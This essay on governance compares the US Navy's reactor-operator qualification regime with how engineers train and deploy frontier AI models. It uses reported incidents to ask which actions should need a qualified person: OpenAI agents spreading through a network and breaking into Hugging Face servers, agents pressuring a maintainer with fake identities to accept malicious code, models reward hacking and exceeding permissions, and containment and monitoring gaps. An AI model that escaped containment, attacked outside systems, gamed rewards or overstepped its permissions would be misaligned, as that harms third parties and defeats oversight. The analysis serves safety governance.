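# Qualification and Personal Accountability for Engineers Who Operate Frontier AI Systems: The Naval Reactors Model

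## The naval reactor regime and the AI jobs it might cover

The US Navy requires anyone who operates one of its nuclear reactors to first pass a selection process, about a year of schooling and supervised practice, and a series of examinations. A named officer is in charge whenever the plant is running. The engineers who train, deploy and modify the most capable AI models need no such qualification, and their employers decide who does the work. Should a person have to qualify before doing this work on a model, and then be named as the person accountable for it? An essay in Time has already proposed borrowing from the armed forces, with qualifications and checklists for people who use AI. The naval reactor programme is a more demanding and better documented precedent.

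### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors is a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy. By statute, it is responsible for every stage in the life of a naval propulsion plant, from research and design to disposal, and for choosing, training and assigning the people who run it. The Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), known as the "Gray Book", reports that the fleet had 97 reactors as of December 2024, most of them in 11 aircraft carriers and more than 60 submarines. Two laboratories with nearly 8,000 staff support the fleet, and six shipyards with about 70,000 employees build and overhaul the ships. A small headquarters makes all the major technical decisions. Over 158,000 people have trained and qualified as operators since the programme began. The department reports no reactor accidents in more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor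 in operation for one year), though it is harder to determine how much of that record is due to the training.

In a naval reactor, splitting uranium atoms makes heat, and pressurized water carries the heat round a closed loop to steam generators. The heat boils water in a second, separate loop, and the steam drives the turbines that turn the propellers and supply the ship's electricity. Sailors and officers tend this machinery in watches, fixed periods in which a qualified person is responsible for a running system. The engineering officer of the watch is in charge of the whole propulsion plant. Crews also practice responding to equipment failures and accidents, which the navy calls "casualties", in casualty drills. Trainees learn on a prototype, a working plant on land or in a moored ship.

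Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, built the office. In 1946 the Navy sent him and several others to the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors, and he came away convinced that the Navy should put one in a submarine. Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* describes him back in Washington as a special assistant with no staff or authority, drafting letters for his superiors to sign. The letters worked, and on 4 August 1948 the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch with Rickover at its head. He also secured a post inside the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress had created in 1946 to succeed the wartime bomb project. Yang notes that if one employer refused him something, he could present it as a priority of the other. Westinghouse took on a pressurised-water reactor in 1949, and General Electric began studying a liquid-metal one in 1950. The submarine Nautilus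 got under way on the pressurised-water design in January 1955.

The Navy developed its nuclear training while it was still developing the reactors. Rickover's early recruits had to submit plans for 854 hours of study in subjects such as metallurgy and physics. A reactor school at Oak Ridge, which opened in 1950, soon graduated about 100 people a year, and the first crew of Nautilus reported for nuclear training more than two years before their ship sailed. Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, told a congressional subcommittee that the field had started with no standards, design guides or codes. This history weakens the objection that AI is too young a technology for formal qualification. The objection still has some force, because AI developers have not settled on their methods as the Navy did. After a trial of the liquid-metal design in a second submarine, the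 Navy used pressurised water in every later nuclear warship, and most of what an operator learned on one ship stayed useful on the next.

Rickover ran the programme until 1982, although he was "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry", according to Williams (2026) in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Williams is a former submarine officer who now heads the agency that houses the civilian side of Naval Reactors. Rickover said that Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission had backed him consistently over thirty years and that the Navy had not.

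### The regime from selection to inspection

The Navy first selects applicants who have academic ability and a record that shows no sign of unreliability. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself. Trainees then spend 24 weeks studying theory at Nuclear Power School, where enlisted sailors are taught at first-year college level and officers at graduate level. They spend another 24 weeks at a prototype or moored training ship, operating a real plant under instruction. They take written and oral examinations throughout, and must qualify on a watchstation of an operating reactor before reporting to a ship.

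On board, a newcomer must qualify again on that ship's plant before standing watch. Lectures, drills and further examinations continue for as long as the person serves. Officers must later pass a comprehensive examination that headquarters administers, and must complete a separate course there before commanding a nuclear ship. Individuals answer for what happens on their watch, because Rickover held that responsibility can rest only on a single person. In Rickover's time, headquarters staff and fleet examining boards inspected the crews, each commanding officer wrote to him periodically about plant problems and training, and people who fell below the standard left the programme.

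Rickover told the subcommittee that nobody could keep the parts of his system they liked and discard those that were "too hard". He recalled an admiral whose conventional ships were failing and who asked for a copy of one procedure, for spotting malfunctioning equipment, believing it would solve the problem, but it did not. Rickover had good reason to defend the whole system, so his testimony is weak evidence that no part of it can work alone. It is still a fair warning against relying only on an examination to qualify AI engineers.

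### How companies make and change a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. It consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A training run is the computation that produces or changes the weights.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers and data workers first collect, clean and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pretraining, the model then learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in that material. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) mentions that training runs routinely fail partway and have to restart from a saved checkpoint. Of all the jobs in AI development, managing these runs looks most like operating a reactor plant, because engineers have to watch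 the hardware and the progress of the run, and somebody has to decide when to stop and go back to a checkpoint.

Post-training shapes how the model behaves. Staff show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Researchers write the tasks and the scoring rules. A careless rule can do lasting damage, because if it rewards the model for cheating, training strengthens that behavior.

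Test teams try to find out what the model can do and how it misbehaves, often by running it as an agent that uses software tools to carry out tasks. They run these tests in a closed-off computing environment while security and on-call staff monitor the activity.

Deployment means making the model available for use, whether or not it is sold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, with no plans to offer it outside the company. A release can also happen in stages. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to release its Astra model broadly while at first limiting its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Managers and executives make these decisions more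 than engineers do, so a regime that covered only engineers would miss them.

Engineers continue to modify the model after deployment. They can train it further, connect it to new tools, or give it more computing time to work through a question. The extra computing time improves results on many tasks without changing the model's weights.

People do a shrinking share of this work by hand. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Unlike a naval watchstander, who operates the equipment, an AI engineer may spend the day directing and approving what a model does, and any qualification would have to test for that.

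### Why the question is live in 2026

On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity during a test. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. In July, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and gained full control of at least one machine. These details come from OpenAI's technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises. OpenAI also disclosed that another team had noticed the message board a month before the alert, and that models had sometimes earned rewards in training after exploiting their environment. Anthropic announced a break-out of its own at about the same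 time, and both companies paused some evaluations (Fortune, 2026).

By autumn, the worry extended to whole models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that the companies' strongest internal models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, citing more than two dozen sources. The sources are anonymous, but Anthropic did not deny the difficulty in its reply, and its spokesperson added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

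The outcome of the June episode depended on a judgement by the people on duty, and naval qualification exists to prepare people for such judgements. The November report fits the naval pattern less well because, according to Mills, researchers have not found technical means of controlling the most advanced models. An examiner cannot test an engineer on a procedure that does not exist. Qualification might still teach people to recognise the limits of what they can control, and to stop when they reach them.

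### Regulating the person, the company or the model

A government could regulate the model itself. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell examine approval regulation like that for US drugs, in which a developer runs required experiments and the government decides whether to grant a licence based partly on the results. They find that applying this system unchanged to frontier AI would work poorly in several respects. California's SB 1047, a milder bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An amendment to the bill added a cost threshold of $100 million.

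Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a threshold goes out of date. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly falling below the threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult, since it is unclear whether computation repeated after a failed run should count twice. They would prefer the law to cover companies, based on a measure such as annual spending on AI research or computing power. They expect five to ten firms to be building frontier systems in the United States. A rule for companies could also cover conduct that can't be seen in a model's properties, such as how a firm protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders.

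The remaining option is to regulate the person. Sharma (2025) would require AI engineers to hold licences before building commercial products. Such a rule still has to define whose work is dangerous enough to need a qualified person, and that definition will refer to a class of models or companies. If it classifies models by the computation used to train them, it will have the same problem as SB 1047.

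Naval Reactors approves the design of the plant, directs the laboratories, posts its own representatives in the shipyards and qualifies the operators. Because it does all of this, its experience is hard to use as evidence about AI, where a government might try to qualify people while leaving the design of the models to private firms.

A rule about the people who operate a system can aim to secure competence, trustworthiness or accountability. Competence means understanding the system and being able to run it both when it works and when it fails. Trustworthiness concerns character, since an engineer could pass every examination and still copy the weights for a rival. The Navy screens for it separately. In Rickover's day a serious offence barred an applicant, frequent traffic violations could do so, and illegal drug use after joining ended a career as an operator. Rickover also rejected candidates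 with good grades when he was not convinced that they would run a reactor responsibly under trying conditions. Accountability depends less on the individual's qualities than on whether the organisation has settled in advance who makes each decision. If it has not, even a company full of able, honest people could be unable to say who had let a test continue.

More than one of these explanations fits OpenAI's decision of 27 June. Better training might have led the on-call staff to stop the test. Staff with the same skills might have stopped it if they had known that colleagues had seen the same message board a month earlier. One person with a clear duty to halt a test when in doubt might also have stopped it. Nothing in Axios's account suggests bad faith, so screening for character would probably have made no difference.

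## Deciding which actions need a qualified person

A rule that requires qualified people must specify the work it covers. "AI engineer" is too loose a category, since one engineer may be fixing a billing page while another rewrites the code that scores a model in training. It is more useful to define reserved actions, which only a qualified person may perform on a model or approve. A company or regulator could choose these actions through job-task analysis, which trainers in hazardous industries use to decide what a qualification should cover.

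The analyst watches and interviews the people who do a job, then breaks the job into tasks small enough to observe, such as starting a pump or restoring a training run from a checkpoint. The analyst rates each task by how far harm could spread if somebody did it badly, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how soon the error would show. A task needs no special qualification if a mistake would stay on one machine, set off an alarm at once and take a minute to reverse, but it probably needs one if a mistake could reach millions of users or stay hidden for months. For each task that needs qualification, the analyst writes down what a person has to know and do, and the trainers build the course and the examination from that.

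The Navy trained people on tasks of about this size in the 1970s. *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs* (Denton, 1979) describes the "practical factors" that students had to complete during watches on a prototype reactor, such as starting up or shutting down a piece of equipment. The student talked through the operation with an instructor and then carried it out. A list of such tasks is easier to write for a reactor, where the equipment stays the same for years, than for AI development. An AI list would also have to cover anyone who tells an agent to do a task, because agents now take many of these actions.

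### Civil plants and ships

Denton directed reactor regulation at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil nuclear power in the United States. The NRC's commissioners asked for the comparison with the Navy on 30 April 1979, a month after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant.

At civil plants, anyone who manipulated the reactor controls needed an operator's licence, and anyone who directed those operators needed a senior licence. In practice, these people were the control-room operators and their immediate supervisor. The people who ran the rest of the plant completed a training programme but held no licence.

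Every enlisted operator on a nuclear ship qualified, which required detailed knowledge of his own trade's systems and general knowledge of all the others. These operators worked under a few officers, who were the only people qualified on every watchstation. In the civil system, only a few people held licences, and Denton points out that a civil licence covered all the systems in the plant.

An AI company following the civil pattern would license the people who start large training runs, change weights or release models, and their managers. One following the naval pattern would qualify nearly everyone who works on a model, each for their own job, including whoever writes a single scoring rule or sets up the network for a test. Which pattern suits AI depends on where the errors come from, and several companies and one government institute have disclosed errors since early 2025.

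### Two failures of Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed that prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users spotted the fault, and Grok returned to normal after a few hours.

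In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got through. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

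Less than two months later Grok failed again, this time after an ordinary software update. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code upstream of the chatbot, which unexpectedly brought back discarded instructions about how to treat users' posts. Grok started to publish antisemitic replies, some of them praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. The company then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

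xAI's own account, which Willison (2025) quotes, dates the discovery to the morning of 8 July. Engineers had to experiment with removing parts of the instructions before they could tell which lines had caused the trouble. One of them told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to echo whatever hatred was already in the thread. A reviewer could easily have read those two lines and approved them. The round-the-clock team that xAI had announced in May did not prevent a failure lasting most of a day.

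Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). If he was right, part of the fault lay in how xAI had trained the model, and a person qualified only to edit prompts could not have fixed that part.

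### Errors in training runs

A training run that proceeds smoothly while the model learns the wrong thing is much harder for engineers to notice than a crash, which stops the run.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company tried to prevent this while training Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small set of customers. Much of the work concerned environments, which are the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. Each environment comes with code that calculates the reward. Before training, Anthropic checks the environments for ways to earn reward by cheating and for mismatches between the instructions and the scoring. Staff found and fixed many faults, but some bad environments still got through.

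During the run, automated monitors read the model's attempts at the tasks. When they find cheating, staff look for the cause and patch the scoring or the environment. Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on a set of realistic cheats, and it detected about 90% of them often enough for the cheat to count as a severe problem. The company also logs every attempt so staff can investigate later. It avoids training directly against its monitors, because a model can learn to satisfy a monitor without behaving better elsewhere.

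The work continued after Anthropic's employees began using the model. Some of them saw it exceed its permissions or take destructive shortcuts when something blocked it, and the company added new environments that penalised such behaviour. Unlike an operator's actions at a control panel, the decisions that shape the model are mostly edits to code and data, made by different people and often well before the run they affect.

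One technical error got past all these checks and gave the reward code in some environments access to the model's reasoning, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Developers who want to use those notes to detect bad behaviour try to keep them out of the scoring, because training may otherwise favour notes that look good, making them less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. The error affected about 8% of training attempts, in tasks involving computer use, office work and some science and engineering. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

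Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. The company judged that this and other mistakes posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of capability, but acknowledged that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

It was at least the second time this had happened. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood, an AI safety research group, suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that this happened because many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure they all avoided the mistake.

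Redwood thinks inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error, and the arithmetic supports this. If 8% of attempts contain a fault, the chance that 100 random attempts include none with the fault is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. If only 0.01% of attempts contain a fault, the same inspection would miss it about 99% of the time. The inspector also has to know to look for exposed reasoning.

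Redwood Research estimates that it should have taken a few person-hours to notice the error in the earlier models, and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that would catch most such faults before training. This is a reason not to require an elaborate qualification for this task. A clear instruction, a sampling check and one person in charge of it might have been enough.

### A test with the safeguards off

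The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability, and it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. Staff had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. Both choices were common practice among evaluators.

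In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

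AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The team found the transfers through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran. AISI has since set out to build one, tighten network controls, and check that each task has a legitimate solution. In some runs, a faulty prompt had implied that the task had no legitimate solution. Evaluators must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

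Nobody at AISI appears to have broken a rule. Staff had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and AISI concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

### Sorting six actions

This section applies the questions about spread, reversal and detection to six things that AI engineers do. The answers are a first attempt, and a company would need to test them against its own systems.

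| Action | How far harm could spread | Can anyone undo it? | When an error would show | Reserve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy weights | Anywhere, once a copy leaves the company | No | Perhaps never | Always |
| Edit reward code | Into the model, and into later models trained on its output | Only by retraining | Weeks or months later | For any model that people will use |
| Give an agent production access | Every live system the agent can change | In part | Depends on the monitoring | If the agent can alter or delete things |
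| Disable a safeguard for a test | Outside the organisation, if the agent can get online | Not once it has acted outside | Possibly days later | If the agent can reach outside systems |
| Edit a system prompt | Every user at once | The prompt, but not the published replies | Within hours | On a public service |
| Start a large run | Mostly within the company until someone uses the model | Yes, at the cost of wasted computing | At once for a crash, late for bad training | When the model will act with tools |

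Of the actions considered, starting a large training run has the weakest case for requiring a qualified person, although it most resembles starting a reactor. During pretraining the model only predicts text, and engineers can stop the run and discard the result. The case is stronger for reinforcement learning if the model is using tools. Anthropic runs those actions inside sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to contain the model, but warns that configuration mistakes could sometimes let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape.

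Production access means access to the live systems that a company depends on. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster by mistake. Automated monitoring flagged both incidents, but a later filter that selected what to show researchers did not pass them on. An engineer who grants production access therefore cannot assume that someone will quickly hear about the damage.

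These rules would have covered the May 2025 change to Grok, which falls under "edit a system prompt". But xAI already required a review, and somebody bypassed it. Requiring the editor to be qualified as well would have made little difference unless the software itself blocked unapproved changes.

The rule might not have stopped the July failure, because the engineer was updating code and may not have thought of that as editing a prompt. The rule would have to cover any change to the instructions a live model receives, wherever the change is made. Even then, the approver would need to test the finished prompt on real posts, since the harmful lines looked fairly innocent on the page.

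The training error shows a similar gap. Anthropic describes a technical fault that gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning. If the fault was in the surrounding software, the person who introduced it may never have edited any reward code. A rule covering everything that feeds into the reward would have applied to that person, but someone would still have had to make the right check to catch the fault.

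AISI's test clearly meets the condition for a reserved action. A qualified person would probably have approved it anyway, since specialists had chosen the set-up and other evaluators did the same. An approval that covered only a named model and lapsed when a stronger one arrived might have helped, because somebody would have had to reconsider internet access.

Two important decisions are missing from the list of six and should be added. One is to let a test continue after an alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June 2026 without having to touch the model. An analyst who records only the changes that engineers make will miss cases like this, where the dangerous choice is to leave something running. The other is to let a company's own employees start using a new model. Anthropic admits that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally.

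### A short list or a long one

Much of the case for a short list comes from the volume of work. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and a small group of qualified people could not read all of it carefully. If they had to approve hundreds of changes a day, they would soon start approving them unread. A short list is also easier to build into software, and it leaves researchers free to run the many small experiments their work depends on.

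The incidents give some support to a longer list of actions that need a qualified person. The July update to Grok and the training error both seem to have begun as routine engineering, so a list limited to dramatic actions, such as releasing a model, would have left them out. The naval pattern accommodates a longer list by requiring less of each person. Someone who builds one environment doesn't have to know how to manage an entire training run, but does have to know that the reward code must not have access to the model's reasoning. If Redwood's guess about the parallel groups is right, every group needed to know this, and licensing a few senior people would not have spread the knowledge.

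On this evidence, many narrow qualifications would suit AI development better than a few broad licences. But the evidence is thin, consisting of four incidents at three organisations that each decided how much to disclose. A long list of qualifications also needs constant revision. If a qualification takes months to write and examine, engineers may have stopped doing the task it covers by the time it is ready.

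### Approval by a second person

A company can qualify fewer people if it lets anyone prepare a reserved action but requires a qualified colleague to approve it. Anthropic already uses two-party authorisation to control access to its model weights. *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published in May 2025 when the company adopted stricter safeguards, mentions this among more than 100 security controls. The accompanying report also lists controls on how staff change the company's systems.

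By April 2026, Anthropic required a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights and other sensitive resources. This security measure keeps a thief who takes over one employee's account from reaching the weights with that account alone. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. The weights of a large model fill several terabytes, so the limits slow down anyone copying them and give the security team a better chance of noticing.

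Code goes through a looser form of the same process. Before a change enters Anthropic's shared codebases, people review it, and a Claude model checks it for security flaws and for differences between its intended and actual behavior. Anthropic says the reviews cover the large majority of the nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some of the research code. If staff write new environments as research code, some could reach a training run without a second person having read them.

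A second approver helps most against theft and carelessness, and less when both people share the same mistaken belief, as evaluators generally did about internet access before AISI's incident. At Anthropic, the approver of a request involving model weights must be another employee. Under the naval model, that person would also need to have qualified on the action in question, and so know what might go wrong with it.

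Two colleagues could also agree to steal the weights together. Anthropic designed its protections to stop most outside criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Many of the people who approve reserved actions would have such access, so the company would rely heavily on having chosen them well.

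## Selecting and training the people

In 1979, the companies that ran civil nuclear plants chose their own operators, and the NRC only offered guidance. The Navy controlled selection directly, as Denton noted. A government that wanted to qualify AI engineers would probably start in the NRC's position, because private companies already employ them. The government could leave hiring to the companies and still decide who may take reserved actions.

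### How the Navy chose its operators

The first nuclear ships took officers who already had experience at sea. Rickover told Congress in 1979 that he had known this was not the best way but had no choice. From 1960 the Navy also recruited top students straight from the Naval Academy and other colleges, and by 1979 these recruits made up more than 95% of officers entering the programme.

An officer candidate needed a degree that included enough mathematics and science. The Navy's personnel bureau screened college records with advice from Naval Reactors, and several of Rickover's senior staff interviewed each candidate before Rickover did. Enlisted applicants needed a high school diploma, at least a C in a year of algebra, and strong results on aptitude tests. When more trainees started to drop out as the programme grew, the Navy raised its educational requirements.

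Senior naval officers pressed Rickover for years to drop the interview, set an academic standard for entry, and let the course weed out anyone unsuitable. He refused, partly because he thought college grades had lost much of their meaning, and the interviews saved the cost of training people with good grades who would fail the course. His more basic reason was that some people could pass the academic course and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor.

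The Navy could have tested the first reason by admitting some candidates he expected to fail and counting how many did. The second is much harder to test, because the people he rejected never ran a reactor. An AI company that interviewed engineers for judgement would have the same difficulty, because it could compare its interviewers' predictions with later performance only for the people it accepted.

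### From the classroom to a working plant

In Rickover's time, Nuclear Power School lasted six months and included about 700 hours of classes. Officers studied subjects such as reactor dynamics, heat transfer, chemistry and materials. The teaching focused on the job, and even the mathematics instructors used formulas students would need in their other classes. The school aimed to teach operators why they were doing something as well as what to do. Instructors marked homework daily and gave weak students compulsory extra lessons.

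Enlisted trainees who failed could still serve on conventional ships, because the Navy had first taught them an ordinary engineering trade. This probably made it easier to fail them. If an engineer fails, an AI company could likewise move them to work that involves no reserved actions.

Students then spent 26 weeks at one of eight prototypes. For the first five weeks they were at the site 12 hours a day, attending lectures on that plant and tracing its systems by hand. They then joined crews that kept the plant running around the clock. From about the ninth week they stood watches under instruction, at first with the reactor at constant power and later during startups, shutdowns and casualty drills. A qualified instructor remained responsible for the watch station and stopped any student who began to make a mistake.

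At one prototype, officers had to stand at least about 180 hours of these training watches. They spent 70% of that time at stations other than engineering officer of the watch, so they practised the jobs of the people they would later supervise. Once students had qualified, they stood watches without an instructor until their class graduated.

The sequence has changed little. MyNavyHR, the Navy's personnel website, lists about 13 weeks of trade school for a machinist's mate, followed by the theory course and the prototype. An enlisted operator therefore trains for more than a year after basic training.

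The Navy now does this practical training at two sites. In Charleston, South Carolina, students learn on moored training ships, and the training unit has sent more than 1,000 sailors a year to the fleet since 1989, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *NPTU Charleston*. Because the training relies on real plants, it can stop for years when a plant is out of service. The site at Ballston Spa, New York, trained no students for seven and a half years and could not resume until engineers had refuelled and overhauled one prototype and removed the fuel from another, as Rabbipal (2026) reports in *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command*. The site has since certified more than 200 operators.

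### The argument about simulators

Rickover would not let simulators replace the prototype. He argued that when a trainee makes a mistake on a simulator, the instructor moves a switch back and carries on, so trainees come to expect no consequences from their actions. On a submerged submarine, the same mistake could shut down the reactor with an enemy nearby. Companies had offered him simulators to train people quickly, but he wanted to know that his operators could run a "real honest-to-goodness reactor plant". He also pointed out that on the first sea trials of new ships, more than half the crew had never been to sea, yet they had to operate the plant without outside advisers.

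He overstated the difference. At the prototype, too, an instructor stepped in before a student's mistake could do harm. Some procedures never came up during a student's watches, so students spent about 65 hours talking through them with an instructor. A simulator can teach such procedures better than discussion can. Denton describes civil operators using simulators to observe the symptoms of an accident and carry out the immediate response. The prototype's clearest advantage came after qualification, when students ran real equipment with no instructor beside them.

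The Navy now supplements training on working plants with simulators, including large replicas of submarine engine rooms, according to the Department of Energy.

### Is there a settled subject to teach?

The Navy could build its course on physics and chemistry that would not change during a sailor's career. Software engineers have argued for decades about whether their field has a comparable core. In May 1999 the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, opposed licensing software engineers, calling it premature and doubting that it would make software more reliable. The ACM had been working with the IEEE Computer Society to develop software engineering as a profession, but it withdrew from their joint committee in June 2000 because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to a Texas plan for licensing examinations.

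An ACM task force also considered licensing people who write safety-critical software, and unanimously rejected it. Its chairs give the reasons in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* Many of their objections concerned the existing state licences for professional engineers, which required a multiple-choice examination that covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for a company, so the law would have missed almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software. A new rule for AI engineers could avoid both problems.

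Other objections also apply to AI. The task force found no agreed and comprehensive body of knowledge for safety-critical software, and examiners typically took three years to update a licensing examination. It also asked who would need a licence, from those who write the requirements to those who test the code. AI companies can use job-task analysis to answer that question, but the knowledge they need to test will keep changing.

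Supporters of licensing replied that it had helped other fields mature, and that the public was exposed to bad software in the meantime. In a later reply in *Software Engineering*, the computer scientist Parnas (2021) concedes to the ACM that attempts to define a body of knowledge seem doomed, because developers disagree about what matters and much of the material becomes irrelevant within a few years. He would instead base licences on what a person can do with a small set of lasting principles. He adds that licensing will achieve almost nothing until the law reserves some work for licence holders.

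The American licensing examination in software supports his last point. Engineering societies and the Texas licensing board developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, the national council that runs such examinations, first offered it in 2013. The first five sittings together drew 81 candidates, and the council withdrew the examination after April 2019. The low numbers are poor evidence of whether the examination could identify good engineers, because most software engineers did not need a licence to work. Canada has registered professional software engineers since 1999, but Engineers Canada reports that regulating the practice is difficult, partly because it overlaps with other software work.

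Parnas's approach suits AI better than a fixed syllabus. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 suggest some capabilities to teach:

- finding the ways a model could earn reward by cheating;
- tracing everything that feeds into the reward, including data that should not be there;
- checking whether an agent can get out of a test network;
- deciding from incomplete logs whether to stop a run.

The statistics, learning theory and network security behind these skills change fairly slowly, but knowledge of what the latest models can do goes out of date much faster. AISI's staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. A course written then might well have taught it as normal practice, which would have been dangerous by July 2026.

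A year-long course modelled on the Navy's could therefore produce engineers whose knowledge of the models was already a year old. It would make more sense to teach the principles once and add a short course for each new model. The Navy divides its training similarly, teaching general theory at school and the details of a particular plant at the prototype.

### What could serve as a prototype for AI

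The cheapest substitute for a prototype is a small model. A trainee could start a training run, put a deliberate fault in the reward code, watch the model learn to exploit it and then delete the model. Civil reactor operators trained in a similar way in the 1970s. Denton describes two weeks of practical work on a training or research reactor, including ten startups, before trainees moved on to a simulator and their own plant. Practice on a small model would cover the basics of a training run. But a small model may lack the abilities that make a frontier model dangerous, and trainees cannot learn to contain a capable agent by practising on one that never escapes.

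Running a frontier model in a closed environment would come closer to the naval prototype, whose equipment was very much like the ship's, but it would also be riskier. AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations even though specialists had set up the tests, and trainees would probably make more mistakes than they did. The company should treat the exercise as a reserved action, with a qualified instructor responsible for it throughout.

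Replaying past incidents would be safer. An instructor could show trainees the alerts that OpenAI's on-call staff saw on 27 June 2026 and ask whether to stop the test. The instructor would reveal what another team had already seen only after the trainees answered. Rickover's objection to simulators applies here too, because a wrong answer has no consequences for the trainee. Trainees would also expect every exercise to contain a real problem, so the instructor could mix in alerts that turned out to be harmless. Trainees would then have to tell the two apart, as they would at work.

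Trainees could also stand watch over the company's own runs beside a qualified engineer. Their decisions would then have real consequences, and the company would not have to pay for extra computing. But trainees might wait months for a serious incident, so they would still need the replays.

At first there would be no qualified engineers to learn from. The crew of Nautilus had a similar problem. According to Rickover, they studied theory at the laboratory in Pittsburgh, then moved to the prototype once enough of it had been built. AI companies could likewise begin with the people who built their training systems, but this would take some of their most productive engineers away from development.

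### Screening for trustworthiness

None of this training would stop a skilled engineer from stealing the weights. The Navy also screened applicants for character. According to Rickover, even one minor offence could exclude an applicant if it suggested unreliability, and signs of alcohol addiction also excluded applicants. The Navy could make an exception for someone who had tried marijuana a few times before joining, but only if Rickover's staff agreed. After entry, officials reviewed every disciplinary offence, civilian or military, and checked records for poor performance and for disqualifying medical or psychological problems.

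The United States has similar schemes for people who work with nuclear weapons, including the Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program and the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program. Both combine security clearance with medical evaluation, drug testing and continuing reports from supervisors. Officials can take people off sensitive duties while they look into a concern, without first proving misconduct.

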